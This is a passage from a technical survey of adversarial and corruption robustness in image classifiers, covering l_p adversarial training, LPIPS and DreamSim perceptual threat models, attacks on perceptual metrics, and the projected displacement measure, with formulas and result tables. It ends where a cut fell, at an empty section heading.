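In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang and colleagues tested whether l_p training protects networks from JPEG and elastic distortions that an attacker optimises for each picture. Kireev and colleagues summarise the results as showing that l_p training can increase robustness to both. But it doesn't always do so, and training against one kind of perturbation sometimes makes a network weaker against another.

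Transfer was also poor in the worst-case rotation tests by Engstrom and colleagues, but results can be better on random distortions. Ford and colleagues warped MNIST digits by moving pixels along random smooth paths. Their adversarially trained network labelled 93.2% of the warped digits correctly, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary one. But it did worse than the ordinary one on every type of pixel noise they tried.

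### Does it help against occlusion?

The standard benchmarks hardly cover occlusion, but a simple calculation gives an idea of how much protection an l_infinity ball could offer. The worst perturbation in the ball shifts a weighted sum of d pixel values by εmd, where m is the average size of a weight. If all weights have the same size, a patch that covers a share s of the picture and changes each covered value by at most 1 shifts the sum by at most smd. A classifier that withstands the whole ball must therefore withstand every patch with

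$$s\le\varepsilon.$$

At a radius of 8/255, this protects against patches covering up to 3.1% of the picture, or 32 pixels in CIFAR-10. A 5 × 5 patch would be harmless, but a 6 × 6 patch might not be. At 4/255 on an ImageNet picture, the largest safe square is 28 × 28 pixels. At 1/255, the radius that worked best for common corruptions on CIFAR-10, it is only 2 × 2. Even these small limits rest on generous assumptions. Real networks are not weighted sums, and they give more weight to the object than to the background, so a patch on the object can do more damage than this estimate allows.

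The available tests are indirect and give little reason for optimism. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that are difficult for networks, some because of occlusion and some because of unusual backgrounds. On the classes it shares with ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues measured 5.9% accuracy with ordinary training, 5.5% with l_2 training and 5.0% with l_infinity training. These differences are small, and the collection mixes several kinds of difficulty, so the result shows only that norm-ball training brought no visible benefit.

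Pepper noise is a crude form of occlusion because it blots out scattered pixels, much like the lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across digits. Ford and colleagues found that it reduced the robust MNIST network's accuracy to 27.5%, while an ordinary network reached 81.4%. Networks for handwritten digits have peculiar defences, so this large loss may not occur with photographs.

### Larger models and more training data

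Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 larger or more recent vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The paper calls all its tests attacks, but none of them has a norm limit or uses gradients. The tests include ImageNet-C, artistic renditions, changed backgrounds and two kinds of semi-transparent geometric masks over the image. The paper lists none of the 36 models as adversarially trained, so it measures the effects of model size and training data without training inside a norm ball.

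The measure is the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. A fit to training data alone suggests that ten times more data lowers this rate by 3.2 percentage points. But models with more data also tend to be larger. A second fit, which separates the two factors, is

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{pictures})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}),$$

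with the success rate in per cent. Ten times more data then lowers the rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times more parameters lower it by 12.5. The models also differ in architecture and in the quality of their data, so this is a description of 36 existing models and not a prediction of what would happen if someone enlarged one of them. The best model, DINOv2-G, learned from a carefully selected 142 million pictures and had an average success rate of 10.3%.

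Zimmerli and colleagues also provide evidence that one model can be more robust than another to corruptions but less robust to occlusion. They compared versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different training data. A version trained on a heavily filtered collection made fewer new errors than another version on ImageNet-C at every severity. But it did worse under the most opaque circular mask, which had a success rate of 87.7% against it and 77.3% against the other version. They suggest that filtering may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

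Training on the masks themselves helped a great deal. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a faint mask on half of its pictures, then tested it on ten easily distinguished classes with a different, more opaque mask. Its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the original network. Six people scored above 93% on samples of these pictures, so the masks left the objects recognisable. The training also worked for new mask shapes and rotations but failed for new colours. These masks are translucent and spread over the picture, so the result may not hold for a solid object in front of the lens.

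Another recent result concerns the opposite direction, from corruption robustness to norm-ball robustness. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Each network had to compress its description of the picture into two, three, five or ten numbers just before the final class scores.

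| Internal numbers | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Accuracy under attack, l_infinity 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises by 27 points and accuracy under attack by 2.3. The first gain comes almost entirely from better clean accuracy, since every network keeps 85% to 87% of its clean accuracy under corruption. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that weakness under attack is not simply a result of limited capacity.

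These figures are consistent with the link between noise and attacks. An l_infinity perturbation of 2/255 can have an l_2 norm of up to 0.43 on CIFAR-10. The formula for a flat boundary implies that a network is sure to withstand this perturbation if its error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 is below about one in 150,000. A network can make far fewer errors on corrupted pictures and still have an error rate in noise well above that. Training inside the ball moves the boundary much more efficiently, but the experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 show that this may help little with blur and that accuracy on fog can fall.

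## Perceptual distances learned from human judgements

Some researchers keep the ball around each picture but replace the norm with a perceptual distance, which should be small whenever two pictures look alike to people. The best-known example, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, 2018), compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures instead of their pixel values.

### How LPIPS compares two pictures

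The network is an ordinary image classifier, often AlexNet. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in a grid over the image. Each number, or channel, measures how strongly that part of the image matches a pattern the layer has learned, such as an edge at a certain angle.

LPIPS runs both pictures through the network and divides each list by its Euclidean length. It then subtracts one picture's lists from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and squares and adds the results. Finally, it averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers:

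$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat g_l(x)_{ij}-\hat g_l(x')_{ij}\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here ĝ_l(x)_ij is the normalised list at position (i, j) of layer l, H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's grid, and w_l holds the channel weights.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with values at one position of (3, 4) for the first picture and (4, 3) for the second. After normalisation these are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so with weights of 1 the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the distance. If the second picture's values were instead (6, 8), the normalised values would be identical and the contribution would be zero. LPIPS therefore largely ignores changes that strengthen or weaken all the responses together. Lowering a picture's contrast has nearly this effect, but most networks also add constants in each layer, so the distance is not exactly zero.

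The weights are trained on the choices of people who see an original patch and two distorted versions, and pick the version that looks closer to the original. Training adjusts the weights so that the chosen version gets the smaller distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) compared several distances on 12,227 such triples for which all the viewers had made the same choice. LPIPS with AlexNet matched the viewers' choice on 92.4% of the triples, and l_2 distance matched it on 79.7%.

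DreamSim, a distance from 2023, compares whole pictures instead of patches. It describes each picture by one long vector f(x), assembled from the outputs of several large vision transformers, and computes

$$d(x,x')=1-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|f(x')\|_2}.$$

DreamSim is trained on human judgements of about 20,000 triples of computer-generated pictures that differ in things like pose, layout and object shape. This training adjusts its transformers, whereas LPIPS usually leaves its network fixed and fits only the weights on its features. As a result, DreamSim depends more than LPIPS on which objects a picture shows and how they are arranged.

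### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a threat model that permits every change people cannot see. No formula describes that set, so they approximate it with LPIPS. They set all the channel weights to 1 and take the square root of the sum, which makes the distance a Euclidean length. If φ(x) is the list of all normalised features, scaled for the size of each layer, their neural perceptual threat model permits every perturbation δ with

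$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

For very small perturbations, this distance is approximately ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixel values at x. The threat value therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation and on the picture, unlike an l_p norm.

Searching this set is harder than searching a norm ball, because there is no simple rule for bringing a point outside it back to the nearest permitted point. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks. Perceptual projected gradient descent looks for the step that raises the classifier's loss most for a given small change in LPIPS. If ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the best step is

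$$\delta^*\ \propto\ (J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla L.$$

If two directions raise the loss equally fast but LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to one of them, the attack moves a hundred times further in the other. For an ImageNet image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, so the attack approximates the step without computing its inverse. If the step leaves the permitted set, the attack uses another approximation to bring the image back.

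The Lagrangian perceptual attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

$$L(x+\delta)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with the excess beyond it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a permitted perturbation that causes an error. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version without the λ search or final projection, so some of its training images may lie slightly outside the limit.

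Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS measures visibility by showing people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. They used seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Even a network with random weights gave a better correlation than l_2. Because these correlations are between group averages, LPIPS may still be wrong about many individual pictures.

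### Results against unseen attacks

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 under five attacks that were not used in perceptual training. The JPEG attack changes a picture's JPEG coefficients in the most harmful way, so it is much harsher than ordinary compression. The warping attack moves pixels, and the recolouring attack changes colours consistently across the picture. The last column gives the share of pictures on which all five attacks failed.

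| Training | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity adversarial | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| l_2 adversarial | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
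| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Perceptual training more than doubles accuracy against all five attacks. The gain comes from warping and recolouring, which l_p norms measure badly. Neither perceptual version beats l_2 training on the JPEG attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by noting that perturbations from the five attacks have very different l_p norms but similar LPIPS distances. One moderate LPIPS limit therefore covers them all, while an l_p ball would have to be huge to do the same.

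On CIFAR-10, the best network trained directly on several attacks withstood all of them on 21.4% of images. A perceptually trained network with AlexNet features reached 27.8% without training on any of these attacks, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the directly trained network. A perceptually trained network that used its own features reached 21.9% with 82.4% clean accuracy, so the two approaches are about equal at similar clean accuracy. However, perceptual training doesn't require a list of attacks in advance.

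Robustness inside the perceptual ball remains very poor. The Lagrangian attack left the best ImageNet-100 network with 2.4% accuracy and the best CIFAR-10 network with 9.8%.

### LPIPS and common corruptions

Most blurs and occlusions are easy to see, so they fall outside a threat model limited to invisible changes. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for adversarial patches, which may be obvious without changing what the picture shows. LPIPS could still measure the harm done by a visible corruption better than l_2 does.

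Kireev and colleagues computed LPIPS and l_2 distances for the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. LPIPS followed the classifier's errors more closely than l_2 did, except on noise, where LPIPS rose very fast with severity. LPIPS was also a better measure of elastic distortion, because it mostly rose with severity while l_2 fell.

The exception probably arises because LPIPS relies on an ordinary classifier's features. The classifier's early layers respond strongly to the false edges that noise creates, which would inflate the LPIPS distance even where the object is easy to recognise.

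If LPIPS is a better measure, training inside an LPIPS ball might help more against corruptions than training inside an l_2 ball. Laidlaw and colleagues report that perceptual training improved the relative mCE on common corruptions compared with other adversarial training. However, relative mCE can improve even if the network classifies fewer corrupted pictures correctly. Kireev and colleagues instead measured plain accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, where fast perceptual adversarial training scored 80.6% in one comparison and 82.4% in another. Both scores are below the 83.4% that l_2 training reached at its best radius.

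Kireev and colleagues then proposed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which avoids the difficult search through images. In outline, the attacker changes the network's internal features directly, within simple limits, without having to find an image that produces those features. This relaxes the LPIPS ball because it also allows many combinations of feature changes that no image could produce.

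| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 adversarial | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 84.1% | 48.8% |

The gains of 0.7 and 0.4 points are small, and the second could easily be due to chance. AugMix alone does much better on both datasets. RLAT is more useful as an addition to other methods. Kireev and colleagues found that combining it with AugMix and other augmentation methods improved on those methods alone. The choice of distance thus seems to matter less for corruption accuracy than the choice of training images.

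### Tiny changes that fool the distance

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and tiny perturbations can fool neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu used their 12,227 triples to test how easily this happens. They perturbed the distorted picture that was closer to the original until the distance ranked it as the further of the two. The perturbation is practically invisible, so people's ranking should stay the same.

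The main attack was projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 3.8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is slightly less than the standard l_infinity radius for ImageNet. The table shows how often each distance matched human rankings before the attack, and how many of those correct rankings the attack reversed. The share still correct afterwards is calculated from the published counts. DISTS is a later learned distance that compares overall statistics of the features instead of their values at each position.

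| Distance | Correct before attack | Rankings reversed | Still correct | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 79.7% | 24% | 60.5% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 37.5% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 20.4% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 10.5% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72.4% | 67% |

LPIPS is clearly better than l_2 without an attacker, but far worse under attack. DISTS does better than l_2 both before and after the gradient attack, so a learned distance need not be this fragile. However, changing one pixel often defeats DISTS too.

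These attacks show that an LPIPS ball used as a threat model leaves out some invisible perturbations. A classifier could be right everywhere in the ball and still fail on a change that nobody can see. One way to close this gap is to also allow everything in a small l_infinity ball.

The opposite fault, a small LPIPS distance for an obvious, label-changing perturbation, would be more serious because the threat model would require the classifier to ignore the change. Ghildyal and Liu did not test for this, since their attacks only increased the measured distance between similar pictures. The study with human viewers by Laidlaw and colleagues is mildly reassuring, because it included perturbations that their two attacks found within an LPIPS limit, and LPIPS still matched what people noticed. But those attacks were designed to cause classifier errors, so a search for the most visible change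 within the limit might find worse cases.

### Do hardened versions hold up?

One response is to make the distance itself more robust. E-LPIPS averages the LPIPS distance over many random transformations of the two pictures, so a perturbation has to fool the distance across those transformations. ST-LPIPS, by Ghildyal and Liu, changes the network's architecture to make it less sensitive to small shifts.

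Ghildyal and Liu tested both with perturbations built to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, using 2,726 triples on which an invisible warp had fooled it. The table shows what share of other distances' correct rankings the same perturbed pictures reversed.

| Distance | Pixel changes | Warping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG | 35% | 6% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | 26% | 21% | 33% |
| ST-LPIPS, AlexNet | 8% | 4% | 13% |
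| l_2 | 8% | 4% | 12% |

Averaging made E-LPIPS more robust to pixel changes, but warps reversed its rankings more often than those of the VGG version of LPIPS. ST-LPIPS was about as robust as l_2 and matched human judgements much more often on the unperturbed triples (91% against 77%). However, the attacks did not target any of the distances in this table. An attack designed for ST-LPIPS would probably reverse many more of its rankings, just as adapted attacks have lowered the scores of many robust classifiers.

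Another repair is to train the distance adversarially, as one would train a classifier, so that small pixel changes no longer affect it much. "Small" is usually defined by a norm ball. This choice is justified if the ball's radius is tiny, because the ball only has to contain changes that nobody would notice.

### Looking alike and having the same label

Even a distance that matched human vision perfectly would measure how similar two images look, not whether they should get the same label. A photograph taken through a muddy lens looks very different from a clean one but still shows the same truck. Two photographs of a street may look almost identical even though the speed-limit sign reads 30 in one and 80 in the other. If the task is to read the sign, any limit on the distance that is loose enough to allow the mud would also allow the changed digit.

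LPIPS makes this problem worse by averaging over positions. Two normalised lists with no negative entries differ by at most 2 in squared distance. If a change alters only the features in a share s of the positions, then with five layers and all weights equal to 1, the distance used by Laidlaw and colleagues is at most

$$\sqrt{2\times5\times s}.$$

For a detail that fills 2% of the picture, this is about 0.45. The limit for their perceptual attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, so it would permit any change to such a detail, including one that alters the label. Features in deeper layers cover larger regions, so the distance for a real change can exceed 0.45, but averaging still gives small details little influence.

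Results from the networks behind these distances are further evidence that looking alike is different from having the same label. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, 2022) found that among modern networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to match human judgements of similarity less well. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise got their best match from AlexNet, a poor classifier by modern standards. This may be because good classifiers learn to ignore visible differences that don't affect the class.

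Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom need to make unnoticeable changes. Their objection also applies to this threat model, and defining "unnoticeable" more accurately does not answer it.

For coarse classes, such as cats and trucks, a small LPIPS limit is probably safe, since few barely noticeable changes turn one into the other. DreamSim's emphasis on objects may make its distances match such labels more closely. But DreamSim, like LPIPS with a fixed network, gives two pictures the same distance whatever the task. Asking people whether two pictures belong to the same class, instead of whether they look alike, would take the task into account, but would require new judgements for every task.

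## Projected displacement: measuring movement towards other classes

A labelled training set can supply a threat measure for a particular task without new human judgements, because its pictures are already sorted into classes. Muthukumar and colleagues do this with projected displacement (PD), which scores a perturbation by how far it moves a picture towards pictures of other classes. PD should give a low score to a blur that changes many pixel values without making a frog look more like a truck.

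### Unsafe directions and the exact threat

A direction u is a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1. Muthukumar and colleagues call a direction unsafe at x if a long enough step along it leads to a valid picture with a different correct label. Let g*(x, u) be the distance one can travel from x in direction u before the correct label changes. The exact threat of a perturbation δ is

$$d^*(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g^*(x,u)}.$$

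The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the picture in direction u. Dividing by g* expresses this distance as a fraction of the distance to the class boundary. If δ moves the picture 3 units in a direction where the label changes after 4, the fraction is 0.75. Movement away from the boundary counts as zero, and the threat is the largest fraction over all unsafe directions.

This threat depends on the direction of the perturbation and on the picture, and it can differ between δ and −δ.

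Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier h* is never penalised under a threat limit of 1. If a perturbation δ changes the correct label, then δ itself points in an unsafe direction, and it is longer than g* in that direction because the label changes along the way. The threat is at least the length of δ divided by g*, which is more than 1. The limit therefore excludes every label-changing perturbation, so a classifier that changes a correct answer within the limit has made a real mistake.

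The theorem doesn't promise that harmless changes score below 1. Suppose the class boundary near a picture is flat and lies at distance D, and a perturbation of length b runs parallel to it. The label never changes. But an unsafe direction at 45 degrees reaches the boundary after √2·D, and the perturbation moves the picture b/√2 in that direction, so the threat is

$$\frac{b/\sqrt2}{\sqrt2\,D}=\frac{b}{2D}.$$

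In an example by Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation of l_2 norm 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, so the class boundary is at most 19 away. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an l_2 norm of 38.8 on such a picture. If the boundary were flat, the exact threat of this noise would be at least 1.02, although anyone can still see the goldfinch.

### The practical version

The exact threat is impossible to compute because it requires the correct label of every possible picture. The practical version stores 50 training pictures from each class. A program selects them by starting with a random picture from the class and repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen. For an ImageNet picture, the 999 other classes provide 50 × 999 = 49,950 stored pictures, each of which gives one unsafe direction.

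The distance to the class boundary is also unknown, so Muthukumar and colleagues use half the distance to the stored picture. If s runs over the stored pictures of other classes, the threat becomes

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{s}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,\,s-x\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|s-x\|_2^2}.$$

Both numbers are heuristic. Using half the distance ensures that replacing x with a stored picture of another class scores at least 2, whereas with the full distance it could score exactly 1 and stay within the limit. Muthukumar and colleagues stored 50 pictures per class because that was the most their computing resources allowed, though 20 were enough for every swap between classes in the training data to score above 1.

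In a simplified example, each picture has only two values. The original is at (0, 0), and pictures of other classes are at (4, 0) and (0, 10). Half their distances from the original are 2 and 5.

| Perturbation | Every l_p norm | Score towards (4, 0) | Score towards (0, 10) | PD threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, −3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

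A limit of 1 excludes only the first perturbation, though every l_p norm gives all three the same size.

At this limit, PD has a simple geometric meaning. For any stored picture s,

$$\langle\delta,\,s-x\rangle\le\tfrac12\|s-x\|_2^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\|x+\delta-s\|_2 .$$

PD therefore permits a changed picture exactly when it is at least as close to the original as to every stored picture of another class. In the example, the point (3, 0) is 3 from the original and 1 from (4, 0), so PD does not permit it. PD still relies on Euclidean distance between pixel values, but it compares distances to different pictures instead of limiting the distance to the original.

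Earlier work used similar regions. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) replaced the norm ball in adversarial training with a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to one training picture than to any other. Pictures of the same class also limit that cell, while PD uses only pictures of other classes. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) combined a ball with half-spaces set by neighbouring samples.

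### Why noise and blur can score low

Two unrelated ImageNet photographs might be 100 apart in l_2, a typical difference of about 0.26 per value. The following estimates use that distance.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a large l_2 norm but no preferred direction. It moves an image towards any one stored picture by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even the largest of 49,950 such movements will rarely exceed 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by half the distance, which is 50, gives a threat of about 0.01.

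For blur, split a picture into coarse patterns and fine patterns f, and suppose the blur removes f completely. The perturbation is then −f. Its inner product with s − x is ‖f‖² minus the overlap between f and the stored picture, which should be close to zero if the two pictures have unrelated detail. The threat is therefore about

$$\frac{2\,\|f\|_2^2}{\|s-x\|_2^2}.$$

If the blur has an l_2 norm of 20, this is 2 × 400/10,000 = 0.08. Fine patterns are weak in most photographs, so removing them moves a picture only slightly towards other pictures. JPEG compression should score low for the same reason.

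Very strong noise scores higher than the estimate suggests, probably because pixel values can't go below black or above white. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 raises a black pixel by about 0.16 on average, since the program sets negative values to zero. White pixels become darker in the same way. This moves the picture towards grey, in addition to the random changes.

### A convex set with simple projections

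Each stored picture limits how far δ may move in one direction. The perturbations within that limit form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The permitted set is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted perturbations is also permitted.

Convexity makes it easier to adapt existing attacks, which must bring perturbations back into the permitted set. The quick method is to divide δ by its threat. Scaling a perturbation scales its threat by the same factor, so the result has a threat of exactly 1. In the two-value example, (3, 3) has a threat of 1.5 and becomes (2, 2). But only the first value was too large. Projection onto the half-space reduces just that value and gives (2, 3), which leaves the attacker with a larger perturbation.

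With thousands of half-spaces, the program repeatedly projects onto the one that δ violates most. This procedure can end at a permitted perturbation that isn't the nearest one when the half-spaces don't meet at right angles, although Muthukumar and colleagues describe it as an exact projection.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* used a simpler rule during training. Its algorithm checked whether each attack step had violated any constraint, instead of projecting after the step.

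### Scores for corrupted ImageNet pictures

To test PD, Muthukumar and colleagues applied corruptions from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ to 5,000 random validation pictures at five severities, and treated them all as label-preserving. For label-changing perturbations, they used the difference between two validation pictures of different classes, so that adding it to one picture produces the other. They mention 30 types of corruption in the text but list 28 in the accompanying table. Zoom blur, which appears only in the supplement, would make 29.

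The table gives average scores for six groups of corruptions. DreamSim is the perceptual distance trained on judgements of whole pictures. The limits are 1 for projected displacement (PD) and 0.25 for DreamSim, each roughly half the average score for label-changing perturbations.

| Corruptions | PD, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | DreamSim, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
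| Compression | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Noise | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Digital | 0.41 | 1.25 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Weather | 0.89 | 1.53 | 2.30 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The averages for blur, compression and occlusion stay below the PD limit at every severity. DreamSim's averages for blur and noise exceed its limit at severity 5. The digital group has a high PD average, but PD differs greatly between the corruptions in it (brightness, contrast, saturation and elastic distortion).

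Muthukumar and colleagues then divided the corruptions into four groups, using an l_infinity limit of 0.5.

| | l_infinity up to 0.5 | l_infinity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **PD up to 1** | Most corruptions at severity 1 | Strong blur and Gaussian noise |
| **PD above 1** | A few corruptions with moderate pixel changes | Strong weather and digital corruptions |

Some blur, noise and occlusion corruptions exceed the l_infinity limit even at severity 1. Strong corruptions often have l_infinity norms as large as those of label-changing perturbations, so no l_infinity limit separates the two. A limit on PD or DreamSim can exclude the average label-changing perturbation and still admit most corruptions.

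Averages don't show whether the limit works for individual pictures. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues), the conference version of the paper, gives PD values for the rose hip picture whose four perturbations have equal l_infinity norms. The saturation change scores 0.38, the noise 0.82, the motion blur 1.30 and the label-changing perturbation 3.16. A limit of 1 therefore excludes the motion blur, although the blurred picture still shows a rose hip.

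The supplement also lists scores for a photograph of a lionfish. This table gives some of them, all for corruptions at severity 5. The "PD with mask" column uses a variant that counts only changes to the object.

| Change to the lionfish | l_infinity | PD | PD with mask | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.23 |
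| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.18 |
| Spatter | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Inverse sparkles | 0.72 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 2.19 | 0.53 |
| Picture of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 2.51 | 0.64 |

The PD threat of occlusions varies more than their average suggests. On this picture, it is 0.24 for the checkerboard of cut-out squares and 1.75 for inverse sparkles. Impulse noise has the same l_infinity norm as the label-changing perturbation, 0.90, but a PD threat of only 0.57. The l_2 norm also ranks the label-changing perturbation highest here, but only slightly above snow. The four-way comparison above omits l_2, which is harder for PD to outperform than l_infinity.

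### Fog, contrast and brightness

PD gives high scores to any change that moves a picture towards a plain grey one. Suppose one of the stored pictures from another class is almost uniformly grey, and call it m. Reducing the contrast of x to a fraction c moves it towards m by (1 − c)(m − x), and the threat from that direction is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\|m-x\|_2^2}{\tfrac12\|m-x\|_2^2}=2(1-c).$$

Removing more than half the contrast thus exceeds the limit. Grey fog has a similar effect, because it mixes the picture with a pale, nearly uniform one. Little may be left to recognise at the highest severities, which is how Muthukumar and colleagues defend the high scores. However, the average for weather corruptions already reaches 1.53 at severity 2, where that defence is weaker.

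Brightness is a clearer mistake. Suppose a stored picture is on average 0.3 lighter than x, and the remaining differences between them have a typical size of 0.2 per value. Brightening x by 0.3 then gives

$$\frac{2\times0.3\times0.3}{0.3^2+0.2^2}\approx1.4.$$

The brightened picture of a lionfish still shows a lionfish, but it is closer to the lighter photograph from another class than to its own original. Its projected displacement (PD) is 1.41, while its DreamSim score of 0.20 is within DreamSim's limit. PD can therefore exclude brightening, even though brightening barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

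### Does a high score mean a different class?

The label-changing perturbations in the experiment are unusually easy to detect, since each replaces the entire picture. The grey picture m shows why they score high. Let x̃ be any photograph unrelated to x, so that its pattern of light and dark doesn't match that of x. Then

$$\langle\tilde x-x,\,m-x\rangle=\|m-x\|_2^2+\langle\tilde x-m,\,m-x\rangle\approx\|m-x\|_2^2,$$

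and the threat is about 2. This calculation never uses the class of x̃. A second photograph of a rose hip would score about as high as a photograph of a truck, although the correct label stays the same.

The limit of 1 is about half the average in the experiment, so that average was also roughly 2. The experiment can't rule out that a grey picture produced the scores, though the match doesn't prove it. A useful control would replace each picture with another of the same class and compare the scores. If they were equally high, PD would be detecting unrelated pictures instead of new labels.

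The opposite problem arises when a small change alters the label. No perturbation can move a picture further in any direction than its own length, so

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)\ \le\ \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\tfrac12\min_s\|s-x\|_2}.$$

Every perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest stored picture therefore scores below 1. The change from goldfinch to pineapple has a norm of 19, so PD permits it unless some stored picture of another class lies within 38 of the goldfinch picture, a typical difference of about 0.1 per value. Few unrelated photographs are that similar, apart from very plain ones, so a classifier would probably have to label the pineapple a goldfinch to pass the test.

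The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the exact threat, which covers every route to another class. The practical version covers only straight lines to 49,950 whole photographs. Halfway along such a line, the picture looks like a double exposure. Someone turning a goldfinch into a pineapple would alter the bird and leave the background alone, and that change may hardly resemble a step towards any stored photograph.

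The number of directions also leaves large gaps. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so perturbations at right angles to all 49,950 directions form a space of at least

$$150{,}528-49{,}950=100{,}578$$

dimensions, or two thirds of the total. PD gives every perturbation in it a threat of zero, whatever its size. Many of these perturbations probably look like fine noise, which is why PD suits noise so well. But an attacker can also search this space for patterns that fool a classifier, and a change in fine texture that distinguishes two dog breeds could lie largely inside it.

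Occlusion scores low partly for the same reason. If the nearest stored picture is 100 away, an opaque 50 × 50 patch with an l_2 norm of 43.3 has a threat of at most 43.3/50 = 0.87, wherever it is. PD permits the patch even when it hides a small bird completely. A low average score for occlusion is therefore weak evidence that PD reflects whether the object remains visible.

### Object masks and class hierarchies

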